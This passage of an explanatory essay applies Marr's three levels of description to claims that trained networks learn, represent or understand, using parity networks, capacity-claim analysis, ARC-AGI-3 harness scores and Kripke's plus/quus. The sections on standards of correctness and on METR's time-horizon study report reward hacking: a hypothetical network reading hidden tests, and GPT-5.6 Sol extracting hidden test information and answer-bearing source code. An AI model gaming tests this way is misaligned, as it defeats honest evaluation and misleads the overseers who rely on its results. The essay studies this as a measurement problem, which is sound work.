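# Three levels of description for judging whether a trained system learns, represents or understands

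## The three levels and where they come from

People often describe neural networks in mental terms, saying that a language model has learned arithmetic, represents the position on a chessboard, or understands a question. Levels of description help us work out what such a claim implies and what evidence would bear on it. A neural network is a computing system made of many simple units, and its behaviour depends on numbers set by training, whereas an ordinary program's depends on instructions that somebody wrote. A trained system is such a network together with any software or tools that a claim about it includes. It can be described at three levels. The implementation is its numerical and physical parts. The organization is what those parts stand for and the steps that transform this information. The normative interpretation is the function one takes the system to compute, which determines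 which outputs are right and which are wrong. These levels derive from the work of David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision in the 1970s and held that nobody fully understands an information-processing device without all three descriptions.

### A parity network

Suppose a network receives a sequence of 0s and 1s, one digit at a time. After each digit, it outputs 1 if the sequence so far contains an odd number of 1s, and 0 if it contains an even number. After 1, 0, 1, 1, the right output is 1, because the sequence contains three 1s. Mathematicians call this function parity. For digits x₁ to xₙ, its value is the remainder when x₁ + … + xₙ is divided by 2.

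So much for the function. It leaves open how the network arrives at its outputs, and at least three procedures would do the job for short sequences:

- (A) The bit flip. The network keeps a single bit, which starts at 0. Each 1 in the input flips it, each 0 leaves it alone, and the bit is the output.
- (B) The capped counter. The network counts the 1s, but the count stops at 15. The output is 1 if the count is odd and 0 if it is even, so from the fifteenth 1 onwards the output stays at 1.
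- (C) The lookup table. The network holds the answer for each of the 2,046 sequences of length 1 to 10 (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) and outputs 0 for anything longer.

These are three different organizations. The bit flip needs two internal states. The capped counter needs sixteen, for the counts 0 to 15. The lookup table needs 2,048, one for each stored sequence, one for the blank start and one for "too long". All three give the same correct outputs on every sequence of up to ten digits, so their outputs can differ only on longer sequences.

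A unit in a neural network multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function, often one that replaces negative values with zero. The function's output is the unit's activation. After training, the weights stay the same, while the activations change with each input. The architecture specifies how many units there are and which ones feed into which others.

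A bit flip takes three units. Let s be the stored bit and x the new digit, and let each unit output 1 if its sum is above zero and 0 otherwise. An "either" unit computes s + x − 0.5, which is above zero if at least one of the two is 1. A "both" unit computes s + x − 1.5, which is above zero only if both are 1. A third unit subtracts the output of "both" and 0.5 from the output of "either", and its output is the new bit. This is 1 when exactly one of s and x is 1, so the stored bit flips when x is 1 and stays the same when x is 0.

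The implementation is this list of weights and constants, the wiring, and the chip that does the sums. Other implementations could store the same bit. A network could store it as +1 or −1 and reverse the sign at each 1, or spread it over fifty units so that no single unit tracks it. Trained networks tend to look more like this distributed form than like the tidy version above. The weights determine what the network will output on every sequence, including those nobody has tried, and how much damage or rounding error it can take before it fails. But nothing in the list of numbers marks one activation as "the bit".

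### Marr's cash register

Marr (1982) arrived at his scheme through early computer vision, where researchers tried one method after another for finding edges in images, but few compared the methods. He observed that nobody could have proved one was the best, because nobody had formulated precisely what an edge finder should do. The field lacked an account of the task itself, separate from any program or arrangement of neurons that might carry it out.

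Marr's example is a supermarket cash register. The top level, which he called computational theory, describes what the device does and why. The cash register adds, which means it maps pairs of numbers to single numbers, such as 3 and 4 to 7. It adds rather than multiplies because addition fits how shopping should work. Buying nothing should cost nothing, and adding nothing to a purchase should not change its price. The total should not depend on the order in which the goods reach the cashier, or on whether they are sorted into two piles and paid for separately. Buying an item and returning it for a refund should leave a total of zero. Marr took it to be a theorem that these conditions define addition.

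These rules do not quite single out addition. If the rule about piles means associativity, which is how Marr glosses it, the rules are those of a commutative group, and other operations satisfy them too. Suppose a register combined two prices by cubing each, adding the cubes and taking the cube root of the sum. An empty basket would still cost nothing, order and grouping would not matter, and a refund would cancel a purchase. But items priced at 3 and 4 would come to about 4.50. For prices in whole cents, the argument works if we add the rule that n items at one cent each cost n cents. The gap does no harm at the checkout, since everybody already knows the register should add. It matters more when we have only a list of requirements for a system, because more than one function can satisfy a sensible-looking list.

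The middle level describes how the device works, including how it represents its input and output and which algorithm it uses to get from one to the other. Marr defines a representation as a formal system that makes certain information explicit, together with a specification of how it does so. For example, thirty-seven is 37 in Arabic numerals, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals. The choice of representation affects which information is easy to see. Powers of 10 are easy to recognize in Arabic numerals but not in binary, and the reverse is true for powers of 2. The choice also affects which algorithms can be used. The school method of adding the rightmost digits first and carrying works in Arabic numerals and in binary, but not in Roman numerals, which have no place-value digits.

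The bottom level describes how the representation and the algorithm are physically implemented. A child adding with a pencil may follow the same carrying procedure as the wires and transistors of the cash register. Marr also gives the example of a tic-tac-toe machine that W. D. Hillis and B. Silverman built out of Tinkertoys, a children's wooden construction set. It ran a standard algorithm that cannot lose.

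The number of levels has varied. *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, by Marr and Tomaso Poggio (1976), listed four: the nature of the computation, the algorithm, the mechanisms to which the algorithm is committed, and the hardware. An earlier scheme by Werner Reichardt and Poggio, for the fly's visual system, had the organism's behaviour as the top level, and Marr insisted on replacing behaviour with computation. A record of behaviour would describe what the fly does when something looms in front of it, and a computational theory would also explain what has to be worked out from the image for a landing to succeed.

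Marr thought the top level was the most important. He wrote that one cannot understand bird flight by studying only feathers, because the structure of feathers makes sense only to someone who understands aerodynamics. He also described the levels as "coupled, but only loosely", and researchers still disagree about how much a finding at one level can establish about another.

A description moves up from the implementation to the middle level when it leaves out which parts are involved and keeps the pattern in which they work together. The size of the parts doesn't determine the level, so a single unit and a layer of ten thousand units both belong to the implementation. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, and Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive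 Neuroscience*, warn against treating the levels as a scale of sizes, with neurons at the bottom and whole brains at the top. Bechtel and Shagrir call the patterns "patterns of organization" and give an example from molecular biology. When two components each suppress the other, the pair can act as a switch that stays on or off, and this holds over a wide range of conditions whatever the components are. A biologist who has recognized the pattern can predict the switching before knowing which molecules are involved. The bit flip, the capped counter and the lookup table are also patterns of this sort.

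### Newell, Pylyshyn and Dennett

Newell drew the lines elsewhere in *The Knowledge Level* (1980), his presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. He started from the levels that computer engineers already used, from electronic devices through circuits and logic up to programs. Each level has its own components and laws and reduces to the one below, but an engineer can work at one level while knowing almost nothing about the one below. Newell proposed a further level above the program, whose medium is knowledge. Its law, the principle of rationality, is that an agent selects an action if it knows that the action will lead to one of its goals. Predicting behaviour at this level requires knowing what the agent knows and wants, but not what data structures it uses.

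*Leveling the Field*, by Kersten, West and Brook, discusses Newell and Marr alongside the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, who distinguished semantic, symbolic and biological levels. When someone does badly on a memory test, we can describe what happened at the semantic level by saying what information the person failed to recall, at the symbolic level by referring to the capacity of a memory store, and at the biological level by referring to neurons and chemistry. Pylyshyn recognized a level as separate because some regularities can be stated in its vocabulary but not in the vocabulary of the level below.

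The philosopher Daniel Dennett described three stances for predicting a system's behaviour, often using a chess-playing computer as his example. From the physical stance, we predict the computer's moves from its physical state and the laws of nature. From the design stance, we predict them from what its program should do, assuming nothing breaks down. From the intentional stance, we treat the computer as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and predict that it will play what such an agent would. Dennett held that a system is a believer in the fullest sense of the word if we can predict its behaviour well from the intentional stance.

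The levels in these schemes do not correspond exactly. Marr's top level describes a function and the reason for computing it, without attributing beliefs or goals to the system. One can say that the parity network computes parity without saying that it knows anything. Newell's knowledge level and Dennett's intentional stance involve knowledge, goals and rationality. These are much stronger claims, and showing that a system computes a function does not establish them.

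The authors also disagree about what a level is. Kersten and colleagues place their views on a spectrum from Marr, who treats levels as ways of investigating a system, to Newell, who treats them as part of how the world is built. Testing a claim about a trained system does not require Newell's stronger view, only that evidence can count for or against a description at each level.

### Why the top level is normative

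A bare record of a network's outputs contains no errors, because an output is wrong only relative to a claim about what it should have been. If we read the parity network's lookup table as computing parity for sequences of every length, it is wrong on exactly half of the sequences longer than ten digits. If we read it as computing "parity up to ten digits, and otherwise 0", the same network with the same weights is never wrong. The top-level description is normative because it sets a standard, and it is an interpretation because somebody has to propose and defend it rather than read it directly from the weights.

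Marr did not use the name "normative interpretation", which shifts his emphasis toward that of Bayesian modellers of cognition. According to Bechtel and Shagrir, Marr wanted to find the function that a cognitive system actually computes, even if in idealized form. They contrast him with the Bayesians, who characterize the function a system should compute by working out how an ideal reasoner would revise its beliefs in the light of evidence, and then assume that the actual system comes close to it. But Marr's approach also has a normative strand. He wanted theories that could show a computation to be optimal in some sense or guaranteed to work, and his example of a computational theory outside vision was Noam Chomsky's grammar, which specifies what the syntactic analysis of an English sentence "should be" but not how anyone arrives at it.

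Treating the top-level description as a standard makes it possible to say that a network computes parity imperfectly. If the description had to state exactly what the network computes, a network that fails on eleven digits would simply be computing some other function, and it could never be wrong. But if enough errors are allowed, any network could be read as computing any function at all, so an interpretation needs grounds beyond the network's outputs.

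Marr's question "why" is one place to look for such grounds. Bechtel and Shagrir illustrate it with a network of neurons in the brainstem that helps to move the eyes. Its inputs code the eye's velocity and its outputs code the eye's position. Outside the network, position is the integral of velocity over time. This is a reason to read the network as an integrator, because integration gets the eye to the right place and multiplication or factorization would not. The reason lies in the relation between the network and the eye, so inspecting the neurons alone would not reveal it. It also determines what would count as a malfunction. Bechtel and Shagrir add that Marr was too optimistic to assume that the environment always makes such constraints plain.

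### When training has replaced design

The three descriptions of a cash register come from the people who made it. An engineer decided that it should add, chose decimal numerals and a carrying procedure, and drew the circuit. If the register goes wrong, someone can consult the drawings. The engineers of a trained network choose an architecture, training data and a training objective, which is a numerical measure of how bad the network's outputs are. The weights usually begin as random numbers. The training procedure runs examples through the network, works out how a slight change to each weight would affect this measure, adjusts all the weights to improve it, and repeats this many times. This produces a complete list of weights, but nobody has chosen how they are organized.

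The main objective for a large language model, a network that produces text, is next-token prediction. A token is a word or a piece of a word. Given the beginning of a text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If it gave probability p to the token that actually came next, the penalty is −log p, which is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0. Training lowers the average penalty over a very large amount of text.

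The objective alone doesn't supply the missing top-level description, even though it is the one thing that people wrote down. Suppose the parity network's training sequences never exceeded ten digits. The bit flip, the capped counter and the lookup table would all reach a perfect score, so the score doesn't show which of them training produced. The objective also doesn't determine the right output for eleven digits. Whoever trained the network presumably wanted parity, but that intention wasn't part of the score.

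In an influential early attempt to bring Marr's levels into machine learning, *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* (Hamrick and Mohamed, 2020) applied them to learning methods. One of its cases was the Deep Q-Network, a program that learned to play Atari video games. Hamrick and Mohamed put the goal of choosing actions that maximize reward at the computational level. They put Q-learning, a rule for updating estimates of how much future reward an action will bring, at the algorithmic level, and software choices such as the network architecture at the implementation level. They also discussed the complaint that the program does not really know what a paddle or a ball is in the game Breakout. A critic who says this may mean that the goal was wrong, since nothing in it concerns objects, or that this kind of network represents objects badly. An answer to one of these complaints will seem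 irrelevant to a critic who meant the other.

Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, object that an analysis of this kind describes the process of learning, but not what the finished network represents or which procedure it has acquired. They argue that the levels give only trivial answers about the finished network until somebody has interpreted it. Before then, one can just call the activations "the representations" and the whole calculation from input to output "the algorithm". For example, "It multiplies by its weights, sums, and passes the results on" correctly describes how the parity network works, but it would be equally true of a network that implements a bit flip, a capped counter or a lookup table. Davies and Khakzar therefore split the description of the middle level into semantic interpretation, which establishes what properties a network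 represents, and algorithmic interpretation, which establishes what operations it performs on them.

The objection does not refute Hamrick and Mohamed, who aimed to compare methods and help stalled debates about them progress. But it does mean that "Q-learning" does not explain how the trained program plays Breakout. Q-learning describes how the weights changed during training, and two programs trained with the same rule may be organized differently.

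Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, apply all three levels to language models. At the computational level they begin with the training objective, because it is what people understand best about these systems. This leads them to expect that a system trained to predict text will do better when the correct answer is probable text, even in tasks where probability ought to be irrelevant. They report an experiment in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, counted the letters in a list. Its accuracy was 97% when the right answer was 30 and 17% when it was 29, presumably because 30 appears more often in ordinary writing. The training objective helps to explain the wrong answers, but they are wrong by the standard of arithmetic, which was not the training objective.

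Ku and colleagues also use other standards of this kind. The probabilities of an event and its opposite must sum to 1, for example, and GPT-4's judgments systematically break such rules. These are claims about how far a system departs from a norm, and one can make them without access to its weights.

Ku and colleagues' division between the two lower levels fits Marr's less well. Under the algorithmic level they put what researchers infer from behaviour, such as patterns of error or ratings of how similar two colours are. Under implementation they put what researchers find by looking inside the network, including circuits, which are subsets of a network's components that suffice for a given behaviour. They therefore divide the levels roughly by method, whereas Marr divided them by what is being described. A finding that a network's activations encode the state of a board game goes under implementation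 in their scheme, although by Marr's definitions a finding about what is encoded belongs at the algorithmic level. They acknowledge that the distinction between the two levels is less clear in neural networks.

Claims about circuits are best classified by their content. The claim that twelve particular components suffice for a behaviour is about implementation, while the claim that a circuit stores a bit and flips it at each 1 is about organization, regardless of which components do this. According to Vilas and colleagues, many studies of the insides of networks find a part with a causal effect on the output but don't specify how it works. Even careful wording can hide the step from implementation to organization. As an example of a claim about implementation, He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) state that a certain set of neurons encodes whether the subject of a sentence is singular or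 plural. The identity of the neurons is a matter of implementation, but the claim that they encode grammatical number is about organization, and it could be false even if the list of neurons were right.

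## Stating the claim and choosing the standard of correctness

Two people could test whether the parity network "can compute parity" and reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake. They might test different input lengths, such as ten digits and a thousand, or only one of them might keep training the network during the test. A capacity claim is a statement that a system can do something across a range of conditions. Nobody can check such a claim, or a denial of it, until the person making it has specified those conditions.

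### The parts of a capacity claim

Wu (2026), in *Map Users and Mapmakers*, lists five things that a capacity claim should specify: its bearer, the time, the task family, the admissible inputs and the resources. The bearer is whatever is credited with the capacity, which may be the bare network, the network with its software and tools, or the network together with its training procedure. This choice matters because a network can change its weights during training but not after training stops. Time matters too, since a system that keeps its memory between sessions may manage things that it can't do after a reset. The inputs may be a complete rule, examples that follow the rule, or only a chance to investigate, and success with one doesn't guarantee success with another.

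A full claim about the parity network might be that, after training and with its weights fixed, it gives the right output for at least 99% of sequences of one to ten digits, receiving one digit at a time and using no memory beyond its own units. The lookup table passes this test. If we extend the family to twenty digits, the table's score depends on how the tester draws the sequences. The table is right 75% of the time if the tester first picks a length at random, but only about half the time if the tester picks at random from all 2,097,150 sequences, because nearly all of them are longer than ten digits. So a task family has to include how often each kind of case comes up.

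### Harding and Sharadin's conditional analysis

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin start from the view they think most practitioners hold, that a model can do X if it reliably does X under some set of background conditions. For a language model, these conditions include the wording of the prompt and the method for picking each output token from the model's probabilities. The view requires success under only some set of conditions because a model can have an ability (competence) that it doesn't show on a given occasion (performance), as when it fails with one prompt but succeeds with another.

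They object that reliable success can be a coincidence. They imagine Kevin, who sorts Ming vases from forgeries without error because he has seen the same vases before and remembers their labels. In another example, a user tells a language model to output 57 whatever comes next, then asks for 23 + 34. The model gives the right answer without adding the numbers.

They therefore add a condition. A model is able to do X if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds in those cases where the best explanation of its output is that the output was directed at doing X. They call this "trying", without assuming that the model has intentions. To find out what an output was directed at, they suggest changing the input in two ways. Replacing 23 with 24 changes the problem, so the output should change, but replacing the plus sign with the word "plus" does not, so the output should stay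 the same. The model that was told to output 57 fails the first test. An evaluator following their protocol runs these tests under several sets of background conditions, discards every output that fails, and credits the model with the ability if it reliably succeeds on the remaining outputs under at least one set.

The analysis explains refusals well. Developers often train a language model on people's preferences between its outputs, and afterwards it produces hate speech far less often. Harding and Sharadin argue that this training mostly changes how often the model attempts to write hate speech and has little effect on whether an attempt succeeds. Someone who concludes from a string of refusals that the model can't write hate speech has confused how often it makes the attempt with whether the attempt would succeed.

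Discarding outputs is risky, though. Suppose an evaluator tests the lookup table on sequences of up to twenty digits. For anything longer than ten digits the table outputs 0, and changing one digit makes no difference, so the evaluator discards these outputs as non-attempts. The remaining outputs are all correct, so the table gets credit for parity up to twenty digits. Harding and Sharadin advise caution when a model "tries" on only a very narrow range of cases, and they suggest looking at its internal states in such cases. But half the lengths in the test is not a very narrow range. The evaluator needs to say beforehand how much of the task family the attempts must cover, and to treat a block of non-attempts in one part of it as a failure there.

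Harding and Sharadin also discuss an objection that Roderick Chisholm and Keith Lehrer raised in the 1960s against similar analyses of human ability. A person may be unable even to try to do something, although she would succeed if she tried. Suppose training against hate speech worked so well that no prompt could get the model to attempt it. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet we would want to say that the training had removed the ability. Harding and Sharadin reply that the analysis can require some action that is practically available to the model and that would typically result in X if the model tried it. They measure availability by the total probability of the outputs that would count as the action.

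This gives the right verdict on the perfectly trained model, but it makes having an ability depend partly on how likely the model is to attempt certain things, which the analysis was meant to exclude. Somebody also has to choose a cut-off. It seems safer to report separately how often the system attempts the task and how often its attempts succeed.

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) borrows a different approach from psychological testing. It treats a capability as a hidden property that explains and predicts success across tasks. In the simplest model of this kind, a system with ability θ completes a task of difficulty b with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ − b)), so it succeeds half the time when its ability equals the difficulty. This approach doesn't require anyone to decide what each output was directed at, but it does require task difficulty ratings that suit the system. For example,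 a longer sequence is no harder for the bit flip, but an eleventh digit makes the task much harder for the lookup table.

### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based games that come without instructions, so a player has to find out the rules and the goal by experimenting. To play, a language model needs a harness, which is software that passes each frame of the game to the model, carries out the model's moves and controls how much of its earlier work it can see. On 3 September 2026, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI's new model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

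The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed for its own models. The two headline scores also come from different settings for how much the model reasons before it acts. ARC Prize gives the full set:

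| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra does better at the lowest reasoning setting with the Provider Adapter than at the highest with the Standard harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives a likely explanation, though it concerns an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Sol therefore had to work out the game afresh at each move from a record of past moves and brief notes. Changing both settings raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in the higher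 figure, but the scores that ARC Prize published for Astra differ in the same direction.

Harding and Sharadin attribute a model's abilities to the core function that turns a list of tokens into a score for each possible next token, and they count everything around it as background conditions. They look for the conditions that suit a model best, so on their view the 99.9% would be evidence of what Astra itself can do. But they admit that the boundary between model and conditions is largely conventional, and that complex enough scaffolding makes a new model. ARC Prize reports both scores, one to show how models compare under the same minimal interface and the other to show how well a model does with the features its provider built for it.

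Both scores are valid if the claim includes the harness. Astra at its highest setting needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels when it had access to its earlier reasoning, but did much worse with only its own notes. It would have been wrong to conclude from the 62.7% alone that Astra can't learn the remaining games, because it could learn them once it kept its reasoning. The Provider Adapter mainly preserves work that the model has already done, so it can be listed under resources. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, where Astra could write and execute code, and the model built search programs and planners for individual games. Here other software does part of the work, and ARC Prize rightly describes the result as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

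Comparisons between models are misleading when they omit the harness. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. But Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%.

### Where a standard can come from

The rules of a game determine what counts as winning, but most tasks have no such rules, and the possible sources of a standard can conflict. Suppose a company trains a network to write programs and rewards it whenever a program passes a hidden set of tests. The network finds a way to read the tests and writes a program that only prints the expected answers.

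This output is perfect by the training objective. The objective is explicit and helps predict what a system will do, but if it were always the standard, nobody could ever say that a system had learned the wrong thing from a badly chosen reward. The program is a failure by the designer's intention, because the designer wanted code that works on other inputs too. But designers don't have intentions for every task, and the makers of a general-purpose language model never considered most of the tasks that people give it. The task as users understand it often provides a standard in more of these cases. Someone who asks for a program to sort a list wants the list to come out in order, however the network was trained. Listeners will also assume this standard when they hear that a system can add, sort or translate, so a speaker who means another one should say so.

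For minds that nobody designed, the psychologist John Anderson proposed in *The Adaptive Character of Thought* (1990) deriving the standard of correctness from an optimal solution, a method he called rational analysis. The theorist specifies the system's goals, models its environment, assumes as little as possible about its computational limits, works out the optimal behaviour and compares it with the data. If they don't match, the theorist revises the assumptions. Anderson applied this to human memory. Searching memory takes effort, so the information a person is most likely to need should be the easiest to retrieve, and people are less likely to need a piece of information the longer they have gone without using it. By this standard, much of what looks like faulty memory is efficient. But a theorist who can keep adjusting the goals and computational limits until the behaviour comes out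 optimal will never find an error, so the goals need support from something besides the behaviour.

A standard of correctness could also come from a history of selection. Philosophers such as Ruth Millikan hold that a heart is for pumping blood, not for making a thumping noise, because pumping explains why organisms with hearts survived and reproduced. Training provides a rough equivalent, since weights persist when they lower the penalty or raise the reward. But if the network learned to read the tests because this earned rewards, then reading the tests is its function on this account. Wu adds that such an account may also need to connect what something was selected for to what the system can do now.

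The philosopher Donald Davidson thought that we can interpret a speaker only by assuming that most of the speaker's beliefs are true and fit together. Dennett's intentional stance also starts by assuming rationality. On either view, we first look for the beliefs and goals that make the best sense of the behaviour as a whole, and then count whatever still doesn't fit as a mistake. This is awkward for the programming network, because if it reads the tests whenever it can, we make the most sense of it by supposing that it wants to pass them, and then it has made no mistake. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) raises another worry, that people may attribute intentions because they are disposed to see them and not because of anything in the system.

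The right source for the standard of correctness depends on the claim. The users' standard applies to a claim about how well a network serves them, while a biologist asking what a cell is for may need the cell's history. Whoever makes the claim should choose the standard before seeing the results, because the choice can greatly change them.

### How long a task can GPT-5.6 Sol complete?

In June 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length is measured by how long a person needs for the task, regardless of how long the model runs. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR estimates the horizon by giving a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

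METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. It defines cheating as doing better on an evaluation by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, some of Sol's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

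METR normally counts such runs as failures, which gives Sol a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval: 5 to 40 hours). Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gives 71 hours, but the interval runs from 13 to 11,400 hours because several of the most informative long tasks then have no data. METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement.

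If the question is how long a task Sol completes while keeping to the rules, a cheating run is a failure and the relevant estimate is 11.3 hours. Cheating is a success if the question is how often Sol can get a passing mark by any means, which matters for test security. Harding and Sharadin's analysis points to the 71-hour estimate, because a run that seeks the answer key isn't directed at solving the task.

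Leaving out the cheating runs, however, tacitly assumes that Sol would have done as well on those tasks as on similar ones where it didn't cheat. If Sol cheats mostly when it's stuck, 71 hours is too high. Counting every cheating run as a failure assumes that Sol would never have solved those tasks honestly, and counting every one as a success assumes that it always would have. An honest attempt at every task would therefore have given an estimate between 11.3 hours and the upper figure of more than 270 hours, leaving aside sampling error and any cheating that METR missed. To narrow this range, METR would need new runs in which Sol doesn't cheat.

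### Plus and quus

An evaluator can simply announce a standard. It is harder to say what makes it true that a system computes one function and not another. Saul Kripke raised this problem about people in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose you have only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Now someone asks you for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant a different function, "quus":

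x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

Every sum you have done fits quus as well as plus. If you meant quus in the past, the answer that agrees with that meaning is 5. The sceptic asks what fact about you shows that you didn't mean quus. Doing more sums won't help, since the sceptic can always move the limit beyond the largest number you have used.

One natural answer is that you were disposed to say 125 all along. For a neural network, we might even find the mechanism and see that it contains no check for 57. Kripke had two main replies. The first is that dispositions are finite too, because some numbers are too long for anyone to take in. The second is that people are disposed to make mistakes. If meaning were just disposition, someone who regularly forgot to carry would be computing some peculiar function correctly, when we want to say that they are adding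 badly. He made the same point about machines, whose gears can slip and parts can melt. Whether this counts as a malfunction depends on what the designer meant the machine to do.

We can still learn a lot about a network's outputs from its mechanism. If we could read the parity network's weights well enough to find a stored table, we would know that it outputs 0 for every eleven-digit sequence. But whether any of those 0s is a mistake would still depend on which function we take the network to be computing.

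Plus is simpler than quus, which gives an evaluator who needs a working hypothesis a good reason to prefer it. Kripke thought simplicity could not answer the sceptic, because the sceptic doubts that there is any fact for the two hypotheses to be about and so isn't asking which is more likely.

### A device that computes AND or OR

Kripke's argument relies on cases that haven't come up or that may be errors. Oron Shagrir, in *Content, Computation and Externalism* (2001), described a device that raises a similar difficulty even when it never fails and we know everything it does. It has two inputs and one output, and each can be at a low, middle or high voltage. The output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and middle in every other case:

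| First input | Second input low | Second input middle | Second input high |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | middle | middle |
| middle | middle | middle | middle |
| high | middle | middle | high |

If we group the middle voltage with the low one and call both 0, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the device computes AND. If we group the middle voltage with the high one and call both 1, the output is 0 only when both inputs are 0, so the device computes OR. Both readings are correct in every case, and in both, low voltage stands for 0 and high voltage for 1.

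A neural network's activations are also continuous, so anyone who says that a network stores a bit has to say which activations count as 0 and which as 1. Even the top-level description involves a decision about what the inputs and outputs stand for. Bechtel and Shagrir observe that Marr's account of an adding machine already specifies that its inputs and outputs represent numbers, and leaves only the choice of numerals to the level below.

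In *surprisal is Not a Theory*, Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026) make a related criticism of psychologists who take the probability of the next word from whichever language model is at hand. One of the models they examine, RoBERTa, learned to fill in gaps in complete sentences. To get a next-word probability from it, they place a gap at the end of an unfinished sentence. This isn't quite the task RoBERTa was trained on, so the researchers are making a choice when they treat the result as "the probability of the next word".

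### Replies from environment, history and use

The function that Shagrir's device computes depends on what the rest of the equipment does with its output. Suppose the inputs come from two smoke detectors, and the output goes to a sprinkler valve that opens at the middle voltage or above. Then the device computes OR, because either detector is enough to start the water. If the same device takes its inputs from two hand switches and sends its output to a metal press that closes only at high voltage, it computes AND, which keeps both of the operator's hands out of the way.

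Bechtel and Shagrir attribute a reply of this kind to Marr. We would find the algorithm of a pocket calculator whose symbols we can't read more easily if we first knew that it adds. To learn what a biological system computes, Marr proposed looking at its environment. Sharp changes in reflected light often occur at the edges of objects, so there is good reason to interpret early vision as computing a derivative, which picks out sharp changes, and no such reason to interpret it as computing exponents. But this method assumes that the system does its job, which is one of the things a test of a capacity claim should check.

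We can use a system's environment to choose between two functions only if they give different outputs for some input that occurs there. If the parity network never receives more than ten digits, its environment gives no reason to prefer "parity" to "parity up to ten digits". Its training history gives no reason either if the training sequences also had at most ten digits.

Kripke's own answer, which he drew from Wittgenstein, was based on use. Other people count someone as meaning addition if that person's answers generally agree with theirs, and they correct the answers that don't. A shop would take back a calculator that gave 5 for 68 + 57, whatever was inside it. For trained systems this is usually the most helpful of the three replies, because people use these systems for tasks that already have public standards, and the standard for parity applies beyond ten digits. But the standard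 is then outside the network. The same weights could be faulty as a parity checker and work correctly as part of some other machine, so anyone who says that a network computes a function should also be ready to say who is using it or in what surroundings.

The words "learns", "represents" and "understands" involve different levels of description. Someone who says that a system "learns" X assumes a normative interpretation, which defines what counts as X, and claims that a change in the system produced the capacity, however the system turns out to be organized. Someone who says that it "represents" X makes a claim about its organization, that some state stands for X and plays a part in its processing, and assumes a standard by which that state could be wrong. Someone who says that it "understands" X claims that it meets a standard across a wide family of tasks, and does so because of how it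 is organized rather than through memorized answers or lucky shortcuts.

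## What accurate behaviour shows about how a system is organized

We can't tell from correct outputs on sequences of up to ten digits whether the parity network flips a bit, counts to 15 or looks up stored answers. Longer sequences can distinguish these methods, though some are far better for this than others.

### Separating the three parity networks

The lookup table is easy to detect because it gets half of all eleven-digit sequences wrong. It would pass ten random tests at this length only about once in a thousand attempts.

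The capped counter's error is harder to find. Its count stops at 15, so it makes no error until the sixteenth 1. Of the 65,536 sequences of sixteen digits, only one is all 1s. A tester who draws 1,000 of these sequences at random has about a 1.5% chance of including it (1 − (1 − 1/65,536)¹⁰⁰⁰), and would need almost 200,000 draws for a 95% chance. Longer sequences make the error easier to find, because the counter fails on 0.48% of twenty-digit sequences and 25% of thirty-digit ones.

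A tester who has already thought of the capped counter can skip the random draws and enter sixteen 1s. One more input deals with the lookup table:

| Input | Correct output | Bit flip | Capped counter | Lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a 1 followed by ten 0s | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| sixteen 1s | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Of the three candidates, only the bit flip passes both tests. But a counter that stops at 31 would pass too, so the two inputs rule out the two rivals they were meant for but not every alternative. It therefore makes sense to name the rival organizations first and then look for inputs on which their outputs would differ.

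Some rival mechanisms produce the same output for every input. Suppose a network counts the 1s in a cycle of four (0, 1, 2, 3, then 0 again) and outputs 1 whenever the count is 1 or 3. Its output matches the bit flip's for every sequence, although it keeps track of more than parity requires. Philosophers call this underdetermination. The evidence fits two or more incompatible descriptions equally well, and more tests of the same kind can't show which is correct.

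### Anderson's mimicry result and Block's machine

In the 1970s psychologists disagreed about whether people imagine scenes using something like a picture or something like a list of descriptions. John Anderson argued in 1978 that the question could not be settled from behaviour alone, because a theorist who changes the proposed representation can compensate by changing the process that works on it.

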